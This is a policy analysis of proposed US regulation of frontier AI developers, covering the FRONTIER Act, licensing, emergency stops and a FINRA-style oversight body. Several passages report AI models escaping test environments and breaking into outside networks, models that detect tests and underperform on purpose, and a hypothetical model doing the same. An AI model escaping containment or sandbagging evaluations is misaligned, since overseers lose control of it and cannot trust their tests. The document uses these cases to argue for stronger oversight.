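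Republicans made a newer version of the case on 2 December 2026, at a House Oversight subcommittee hearing on AI-driven hacking. Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri said that before Congress writes new laws, he wanted to know where existing ones, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the laws against fraud and theft, are inadequate. He also asked what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed completely by then. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of new technology, urged Congress to "put our existing laws to work", with closer congressional oversight and a more aggressive FTC. He argued that people had designed the test environments, set the goals and supervised the runs, so the models had not simply gone rogue, and the law can require those people to take reasonable care.

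Chilson is right about the human decisions, and a duty of reasonable care avoids the intent problem. That duty works best when victims know who injured them and the developer can afford to pay. OpenAI can surely afford to compensate a software company, but the public learned of Anthropic's incidents only because Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. KQED noted that no law in force required public disclosure. Lawsuits also cannot make up for harm too large for any company to pay for, and the prospect of bankruptcy deters a company less as the possible damage grows beyond its assets.

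Burlison's first demand is reasonable, and the two tests partly meet it. His point about speed is a good argument against writing technical details into a statute, but a weaker one against giving officials lasting powers to inspect, test and stop, which do not depend on how the models work. The problem of speed also applies to the laws he prefers. Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for human hackers, and forty years later its intent requirement makes it hard to use. Democrats at the hearing wanted binding duties instead. Representative Maxwell Frost of Florida said that companies able to build such models must also secure the systems they run them on.

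In its March 2026 legislative recommendations, the White House wrote that "Congress should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as quoted in R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. It recommended that Congress instead support "sector-specific AI applications" through existing regulators with subject expertise and through industry-led standards.

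The recommendation's wording is narrower than a ban on any new body. It would allow a body that tests models without making rules, and it would allow new powers for an existing office. It also covers applications, not the training and testing of general models. Three months later, the same administration used export law on a general model because it had no better tool, and by July it was considering an independent watchdog like the one for stockbrokers. The recommendation still makes sense for applications, but the administration's actions suggest it is incomplete for frontier models.

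Guha and colleagues make the most careful case against a new AI agency. They argue that an AI "super-regulator" would have to take over powers that agencies already hold or coordinate with all of them, which they call "a recipe for turf wars". Their example is the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress assembled from existing agencies after the September 2001 attacks. Critics, including former department officials, say this made coordination worse. Guha and colleagues also doubt that the government could hire enough experts, since fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government. They expect that strengthening existing agencies would bring faster results, and propose that developers report harmful incidents and that the government supervise outside auditors.

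Their warning, like the objection that AI is a general-purpose technology, is much weaker against an agency that covers only frontier developers. No agency holds the powers that were missing in July, so none would have to give them up. The new agency would still have some friction with the FTC over false safety claims, Commerce over exports and the NSA over testing. Congress could reduce it by stating which body decides when they disagree.

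The July events support their proposal for incident reports. The office that collects the reports would pass each one to the responsible agency and identify incidents that no agency covers, so it would continually find gaps in oversight. Reporting needs few staff, and an existing office such as CAISI could run it if Congress made reporting compulsory. But reports arrive after the incident. Officials at CAISI or a new agency would need further powers to inspect a test before it starts or halt one in progress.

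## Choosing the agency's powers

Congress could give a regulator of frontier models powers ranging from keeping a list of developers to vetoing any training run. Most proposals combine some of seven powers, listed here roughly from lightest to heaviest: registration, incident reporting, access to models and records, independent audit, corrective orders, licensing and an emergency stop. The heavier powers can prevent more harm but do more damage when officials use them wrongly. They also depend on the lighter ones, because an agency has to know that a model exists before it can stop it.

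The bill that covers most of this range is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill as the core of an earlier draft without its sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later. The July text was still the latest complete version at that point.

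### Registration, reporting and access

Through registration, the government learns that a developer exists, who owns it and whom to call. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to file these facts every year before it could develop, release or run a frontier model. Officials could not refuse a filing from a company they distrusted, so this is not a licence. Registration costs almost nothing, but the fine for failing to register would be only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, and the companies covered have each spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. The filing would also list no models. President Biden's 2023 order was more useful here because it required companies to report training runs above a compute threshold while they were still planning them. A register of training runs would cost little more than a register of companies and could give an agency months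 of warning.

Incident reporting reveals problems that a developer has noticed but might prefer to keep quiet. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over it. The clause on loss of control has no exception for tests, so it would probably cover escapes like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. California's SB 53 does not cover those escapes. But a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, and Anthropic at first missed its own incidents. The FRONTIER Act also doesn't require a developer to tell the victim, so the government could know about a break-in when the company whose systems the model entered does not.

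Employees often know about a problem before their company admits it. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as an escape. But this wouldn't help an employee who knew that the company was ignoring its own safety rules, and it doesn't protect employees from being fired.

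Access to models and records lets officials check what a developer tells them. Such access is central to S.2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced in September 2025. The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models and would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The FRONTIER Act would give officials less access. The Commerce Department could read a private assessor's report and supporting papers, and could order the largest developers to obtain an extra assessment, but its own staff would have no right to test a model.

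Testers can fail to bring out a dangerous ability, and capable models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Testing also needs skilled staff and creates a security risk, because any copy of the weights kept in a government building could be stolen. Officials can avoid most of that risk by testing on the developer's machines.

### Audits and corrective orders

An audit can check whether a company follows its own rules or whether those rules are good enough. The FRONTIER Act would require both. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. The largest developers would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards are adequate.

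The bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This lets a very useful model carry more risk than a less useful one, which is reasonable in principle. But nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance that a model will help kill more than 50 people, so two honest verifiers could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The verifier also works for the company it judges. To counter this, the bill bans financial conflicts of interest and requires the government to revoke the licence of a verifier that approves models whose safeguards turn out to be inadequate. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the job but removes one incentive to be careful.

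Audits would also be slow to start. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the department licensed the first suitable one. If the department took all the time allowed, the requirement would take effect about 18 months after the bill became law.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a 2026 policy proposal, calls for a public scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. It would also put examiners inside the developers, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. An examiner who works in the building can see a test before it starts, whereas a verifier who reports twice a year will usually read about it afterwards. The obvious danger is that examiners come to see things as their hosts do. Rotating them between companies would help, and with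 so few frontier developers it would take only a small staff.

A corrective order lets a regulator require a fix for a problem it has found. When the Federal Aviation Administration finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it issues an airworthiness directive specifying what owners must inspect or repair and by when. The FRONTIER Act has no quick equivalent for AI. A verifier can recommend a fix, and the developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do. The developer can be fined for failing to answer, but the bill sets no fine for answering that it won't make the fix. The attorney general could ask a court to make a developer follow its published framework, but that would help only if the framework covers the problem. If a problem were urgent but short of a catastrophe, officials could rely only on the verifier's recommendation and a slow lawsuit.

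A corrective order can fail if the regulator misdiagnoses the problem. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. It grounded the aircraft only after a second one crashed the following March, bringing the deaths to 346. Engineers understand aircraft much better than large AI models, so an AI agency would get some of its orders wrong. It should be able to revise them quickly and to order a developer to suspend one function while engineers look for the cause of a problem.

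### Licensing and the example of the FDA

Licensing reverses the burden of proof. Under the lighter powers, a developer may go ahead unless officials find a reason to object, but under licensing it must wait until it has convinced them. The usual model is the FDA's premarket approval. In 1937, a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans. Its maker had not tested it for toxicity, and no law required such a test. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad, Congress also required proof that a drug works.

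The FDA's control over a drug begins well before it is sold. A company first tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA a plan for human trials and waits 30 days, during which the agency can block the trials. Most drugs go through three rounds of trials with growing numbers of people. The company then submits its results, and the FDA decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the use the company proposes.

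This takes years, and patients can die waiting for a drug that later proves good. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year. Officials have reason to err toward delay, because everyone can identify the victims of a bad drug they approved, while few people learn that a delayed drug would have saved them.

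A licence for AI would need a deadline of weeks, and the agency would need enough testers to meet it. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new type of drug within ten months of accepting it, and that is only the last step in approval. Open-weight models are only four to ten months behind the leading models, so a review that slow would often hold back an American model until foreign developers had released something similar, which people could then download without safeguards. Companies that defend computer systems would also have to wait for the better model.

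In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, praised the FDA's control over entry to the market because it makes companies produce evidence they would not otherwise collect. But the FDA judges a drug for a stated use, and the patient who takes the risk is usually the one who might benefit. A foundation model has no single stated use, and it can harm people who never chose to use it. It also passes through several companies before reaching the public, so it isn't obvious which of them should apply for approval. The FDA's powers are also much weaker once a product is on sale, a serious problem for software that changes constantly.

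The objection about stated uses is weaker if the agency looks only for a few severe dangers, such as an ability to break into computer systems. But the developer would then have to prove that these dangers are absent. No accepted test for that exists, whereas drug trials have a recognised standard of evidence that took decades to develop.

A lighter form of licensing would apply to the company rather than to each model. An airline needs a certificate showing that it can operate safely, but doesn't need permission for each flight. A certified AI developer could release models without waiting for approval as long as it kept up its security and testing, and the agency could suspend the certificate if it didn't. This avoids most of the delay but gives less protection against a new model that turns out to be dangerous despite good procedures.

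### The emergency stop

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover training, release or internal use, and could apply to just one function or group of users. This narrower scope would be an improvement on the export letter of June 2026, which in practice resulted in two Claude models being switched off for everybody.

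The secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without notice if the danger was too urgent. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on fresh findings. Courts could review a final order, but generally not a provisional one. For a company with sales of $65 billion a year, a 45-day order against all its models would mean about $8 billion in lost sales before a judge had looked at the evidence. The fine for disobeying would be up to $10 million a day, about 6% of such a company's daily sales, so the threat of up to ten years in prison is probably the stronger deterrent.

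The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from another improvised order. But if the secretary was unwilling to act, the government would have no other way to restrict a model because of that risk, although it could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

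The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to use it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two models had escaped. An order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not unconnected people who have already downloaded an open-weight model.

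### What should bring a developer under the rules

Each of these powers needs a rule for deciding which companies and models it covers. The FRONTIER Act, S.2938 and SB 53 all use a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Compute is convenient because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, estimated that the efficiency of AI algorithms rises about sixfold a year. If that continues, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. A fixed computing threshold would then miss models as dangerous as those Congress meant to cover.

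A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations may already miss many of the best models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so an agency could not rely on outside estimates to determine which models were covered.

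This seriously weakens the FRONTIER Act, because its release reports and emergency orders apply only to models above the threshold. A company that has trained one such model counts as a frontier developer, but those rules still don't cover its models below the threshold, however capable they are. The bill tells the Commerce Department to consider improvements in algorithms when it reviews the threshold, which would normally mean lowering it, but the department may only raise it. This looks like a drafting mistake, or perhaps a concession to companies that feared a growing list of duties. Either way, Congress would need to fix it for the bill to work.

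Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would regulate companies instead of models, and suggested covering those that spend, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argued that many of the risks come from how a company behaves as a whole, including how well it guards its weights and what it does with models it hasn't released. Spending also changes less abruptly than training methods do, and small firms would know that the rules didn't apply to them.

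A spending trigger misses a developer that builds something dangerous cheaply. This matters more as efficiency improves, although the first company to reach a new capability will probably still be a big spender. The FRONTIER Act already has spending tests, but they only add duties for companies that have also crossed the compute threshold. Its "large" developers must have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $10 billion and $5 billion. The revenue requirement is odd because a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing while it worked in secret would escape the safety framework, the audits and the regular reports on internal risks.

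It would be better to decide which companies must register and admit inspectors by their spending, and which safeguards each model needs by its capability. A company near the frontier would then be covered before it trained its next model, however much compute that model used. Congress could add a lower compute threshold to cover unusual newcomers and let the agency adjust it up or down.

### Models kept for internal use

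Many rules on AI take effect when a developer releases a model. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, an agency that tested models only before release might never see the most capable ones.

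Thieves could still steal an unreleased model, or its developer could give it control over important work, including training its successor. A rule triggered by release also encourages a company with worrying test results to avoid scrutiny by keeping the model in-house and continuing to use it. In September, ARI (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

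The FRONTIER Act handles internal use better than most proposals. Large developers would send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the verifiers would cover internal use too. But three months is a long time, given that the Hugging Face intrusion took less than two days. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wants to add rules on containing models because of that incident.

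Requiring approval for every internal use would go too far, because developers constantly build and test new versions, and much of this work is harmless and some of it is safety research. A more practical rule could be modeled on the FDA's rule for human trials. A developer would notify the agency before giving a new model access to important systems or testing it for dangerous skills, and the agency would have a short time to object. Standing rules on isolation and record-keeping would apply to everything else. This would catch a mistake such as Anthropic's open internet connection if somebody checked the connection.

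### The proposals compared

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Outside Congress, OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require CAISI to test frontier models before release. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, goes much further and proposes a 20-year ban on developing superintelligence and mandatory licences for training powerful models. The table compares these two plans with the three bills.

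| Proposal | Before release, the developer must | Can officials block the release? | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Cooperate with Energy Department tests | Only if the developer doesn't cooperate | No power to withdraw a model for being dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Publish a safety framework and risk report; the largest also hire a licensed verifier | Only by emergency order | Report within 72 hours; emergency order if a catastrophe is imminent |
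| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to slow down or shut down the model | By emergency order, if it could cause catastrophic harm | Emergency order |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Submit the model to CAISI for testing | No | Liability for severe harm |
| ControlAI's plan | Obtain a licence before training | Yes | Regulator can revoke the licence |

S.2938 is less strict than it first appears, because a developer that cooperated with testing could release a model even if it did badly. A developer that released a model without cooperating would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The testing would serve mainly to inform permanent rules, which the Energy Department would propose to Congress. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress extended it.

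OpenAI's blueprint has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI's capacity would therefore limit the test's value. The institute also questions the plan to rely on private assessors. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, the government could do the work faster and more independently.

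Other drafts vary in strength. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A month later, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make the release of a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now.

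Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of a separate proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November, but have not yet published its text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An outline can attract support from both parties, but the definitions and thresholds in the eventual text will determine which models the Act covers.

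None of these proposals has become law. In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). About two weeks later, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was promoting (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The states' experience also favours the lighter powers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

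A weak federal law could leave the country with fewer protections than it has now. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own rules for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws this restriction targets. In exchange, the country would get one set of rules and an emergency power that no state has. That is probably a good exchange if the federal rules cover the right models, but not if the compute threshold excludes most of them.

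### One model under each proposal

Suppose a fictional American company, Northfield, trains a model called Heron with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Northfield has spent $15 billion on AI in three years and earned $8 billion. It finishes training in March and starts using Heron to write code and test computer security. In May, Heron escapes a test environment and enters the network of a medical supplier, which doesn't notice. Northfield releases the model in September. In November, criminals use it to shut down the ordering systems of several hospitals, seriously harming 20 patients and causing $300 million in damage.

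If S.2938 were in force, the Energy Department could ask for Heron's weights and test the model before September. The testers might well discover how good it was at hacking. Northfield could still release Heron as long as the company had cooperated, and the bill would give the department no power to withdraw the model in November.

The FRONTIER Act would have more effect in the spring. Northfield would already have a verifier and would have to report the May escape within 72 hours of learning about it. The Commerce Department could then order an extra assessment, but couldn't simply order Northfield to fix its test environment. In September, Northfield would publish a risk report and release Heron without asking permission. The November attack might not count as a critical safety incident. The bill defines catastrophic risk as starting at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or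 more than $1 billion in damage, and criminals' use of a model as a tool is not necessarily a loss of control. To suspend Heron, the commerce secretary would have to find that something much worse than the November attack was about to happen.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI's mandatory test would come before the September release, months after the escape. If CAISI found the hacking ability, it could warn Northfield and other agencies but could not delay the model. The hospitals could sue afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act would ensure that Northfield could shut Heron down, and Homeland Security could order a shutdown if officials judged that the model could cause catastrophic harm. Under ControlAI's plan, Northfield would have needed a licence before training began, and the regulator might have refused it. A refusal could have prevented both incidents, but it would also have prevented everything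 useful that Heron did.

The best chance to prevent the November attack was probably in May. The escape showed that Heron could break into a real company's network and that Northfield's controls had failed. An agency that received incident reports, had its own testers and could issue corrective orders could have made Northfield repair its test environment and strengthen Heron's safeguards against hacking before release. It could have done this without a licensing system or an emergency.

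Suppose Northfield begins a year later. With a sixfold gain in efficiency, it can train an equally capable Heron with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If it has never trained a larger model, neither the FRONTIER Act nor S.2938 applies to it.

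## Choosing the agency's legal form

Once Congress decides what powers a regulator of frontier developers needs, it must decide who should hold them. It could create a standalone commission, add an office to an existing department or rely on a unit in the White House. It could also have a public agency supervise a self-regulatory organisation, which is an industry-funded private body that sets and enforces rules for its members. The choice affects who can dismiss the regulator's leaders and how well their decisions hold up in court.

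### A commission, a department or the White House

*Options for an AI Governance Entity* briefly compares the three governmental forms and is a useful starting point. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank on technology and national security, published it in 2023.

| Form | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone agency | Gathers expertise in one place; adapts quickly; catches problems that fall between agencies | Slow and expensive to set up; may struggle to hire; moves decisions away from sector experts |
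| Office in a department | Cheaper; can use the department's staff and legal authority | The department's older mission may narrow its view; weak where AI touches other agencies' fields |
| White House unit | Neutral ground between agencies | Cannot regulate directly; has limited influence over independent agencies |

The list leaves out protection from the president, which used to be the main reason for choosing a standalone commission. From 1935, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to create independent agencies, whose heads a president could dismiss only for a cause such as neglect of duty. The Court ended this for agencies like the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, in 2025 without claiming any of the causes in the statute, and the Court held 6–3 that he could. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues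 them. The majority considered this executive power and ruled that the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it.

The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve is different. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it ruled for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes that ruling as narrow because it concerned the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. HR Dive reports that the Court also relied on a "long tradition" of independent monetary policy. An AI agency would have no such tradition, and its work would resemble the FTC's, so a president could almost certainly fire its heads at will. A board might keep some protection if it only studied accidents and published advice, since the Court did not rule on bodies without executive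 power, but not if it issued corrective orders.

The choice between a commission and an office in a department now depends mostly on the agency's mission. Representative Trahan's plan for an Office of AI Security would put the work in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports. CAISI already has to both test American models and defend the industry against foreign regulation, so SCSP's worry about a department's older mission was justified. SCSP was also right that an office could borrow its department's authority. Commerce used such authority in June 2026, when it applied export law to two Claude models, although the law fit poorly.

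S.2938 would put its testing programme in the Energy Department, whose national laboratories have powerful computers and long experience with nuclear secrets. But the department also works with AI companies on the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up research with AI. An office in either department would therefore face a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting a technology and regulating it.

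A standalone agency avoids that conflict but takes time to set up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010, even though it took over existing powers and staff from seven agencies. Congress could shorten the wait by giving CAISI binding powers at once and setting a date to move those powers and CAISI's staff to a new agency.

The government has also tried a White House unit, Jay Clayton's task force. As SCSP predicted for such a unit, it can coordinate agencies but can't issue rules. SCSP also expected a White House unit to have little influence over independent agencies such as the FTC. That drawback has largely disappeared because the president can now fire the FTC's members, so a White House unit is a better coordinator than SCSP expected. But there still has to be an agency with legal powers for it to coordinate, and the next president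 can abolish the unit in a day.

### How FINRA works

The form that became most popular in 2026, which SCSP did not consider, is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 American securities firms. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. The industry provides most of FINRA's funding. The SEC must approve most of its rules, and a firm can appeal a punishment to the SEC and then to a federal court.

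The division of authority between private bodies and the SEC has changed a good deal, according to *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In 1934 Congress created the SEC but left stock exchanges wide discretion to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC a few years later, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". A 1938 law extended the arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges and led to the creation of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers.

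Self-regulation then failed in some important ways. In the late 1960s, trading grew so fast that brokers lost track of their paperwork, and many firms collapsed or had to merge. In 1975 Congress required SEC approval or review for many more of the private bodies' rules and punishments, and let the SEC change those rules itself. Even so, in 1996 the SEC censured the dealers' association for neglecting to police members who had kept trading costs on the Nasdaq market artificially high.

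Frazier calls this gradual transfer "federalization" and thinks some of it was justified. The transfer suggests that a lightly supervised AI body would probably come under closer supervision after its first serious failure. Congress would then be adding federal powers during a crisis. Giving the supervising agency those powers at the start would be safer, even if it seldom needed them.

### The plans for an AI version

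In the summer of 2026, the heads of the three leading developers asked for different forms of regulation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with immediate power to block a model. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an American-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, preferred a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

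Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published his plan on 14 July. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the body's board, and the industry would provide most of the money. The body would work in stages:

1. It sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model that passes them counts as a frontier model, whether it is American or foreign, open or closed. Less capable models are exempt.
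2. Developers voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology and for signs of deception, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests that affect national security.
3. It updates its tests, perhaps every three months, and eventually writes secret ones so that developers cannot train their models to pass.
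4. Once the process has proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The benchmarks improve on a compute threshold because they would still cover a dangerous model that took little computation to train. But the developer runs the first tests of whether its model is covered, and a model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose. The plan also begins with review before release, so a body that followed it closely would have had no role in July's escapes from test environments.

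Hassabis hoped the body would be operating "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it in July, Claims Journal reported. The proposal left open how the regulator would raise money, what it would test and what the SEC would do. Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

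OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Citing The Information, Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They had first wanted federal oversight but gave up when the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The body would set standards for testing and incident reports and certify outside auditors, but nobody has explained how it would punish a member.

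An executive order would have achieved less than its supporters hoped, because a president could have invited developers to join the new body but could not have stopped them from leaving. FINRA's power comes from a statute that makes membership a condition of doing business, and no such statute exists for AI developers. The SEC can require companies that sell shares to the public to disclose risks, but this gives it no authority over whether a model is safe.

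The small number of developers causes other problems. FINRA can expel one firm out of thousands with little effect on the rest. In a body with five members, each punishment would remove or weaken a large rival of the other four. They might be too eager to impose it, or too reluctant because they fear being next. If members paid fees in proportion to their AI revenue, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably provide most of the budget, and either could cripple the body by leaving.

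Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so a private body that did this would take a serious legal risk. In 1975, the Supreme Court allowed stock exchanges to fix brokers' commissions because Congress had given the SEC authority to supervise those commissions. AI developers would need a similar law before they could agree to slow down without that legal risk.

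*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) calls the FINRA form reasonable but argues that its success depends on details that Hassabis left open. It compares industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose investments they rated before the 2008 crisis. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by having more public members than industry members on its board, but public members can acquire conflicts of interest too. An AI body would also hold secrets of a kind FINRA never sees. Its early access to every leading developer's models would make it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

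Their solution is to separate funding by function. Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining "safe", while the industry could pay for shared testing equipment. Research organisations such as RAND, which has decades of experience with classified work, would do the evaluations. Developers would have to commit both money and access for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that no company could quietly withdraw either. This is more convincing than relying on the right mix of board members. But the commitment would still be a contract, and only a statute could bind a developer that refused to sign.

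*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* (Steele, 2026) draws a stricter lesson from finance, that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The history of securities regulation supports this. The SEC could correct the dealers' association in 1996 because it had its own investigators and understood the market. It has no comparable knowledge of AI models, so under the Treasury plan it would have had to accept the private body's technical judgement or hire experts to check it. With a self-regulatory organisation, the government therefore needs fewer experts, but it still needs some.

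### How much power a private body may hold

The Constitution also requires a public official to keep the final say when Congress lets private organisations help run a regulatory programme. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA was trying to expel a broker through a fast-track procedure. At an early stage of the case, a federal appeals court in Washington concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision, but it let FINRA continue the proceeding in the meantime.

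A longer dispute concerns horse racing. In 2020 Congress empowered a private authority to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety, under the FTC's supervision. An appeals court struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules, and Congress quickly gave the FTC that power. In 2024 the same court accepted the rulemaking but objected to the authority's enforcement power, while two other appeals courts upheld the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent cases from two of these courts back for reconsideration. It had just ruled, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, that a private company could help run a telephone subsidy programme because the Federal Communications Commission made the decisions.

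For AI, these cases mean that a private body can safely draft standards, test models and recommend repairs. Before a failed test keeps a model off the market, a federal official should review the result and be free to reject it. Hassabis's final stage would therefore need a statute and a supervising agency that understands models well. Frazier points out that every added approval and appeal takes away some of the speed that made self-regulation attractive. He suggests that Congress set deadlines for agency review, decide whether a developer may release a model under interim safeguards while it appeals, and send appeals to one designated court.

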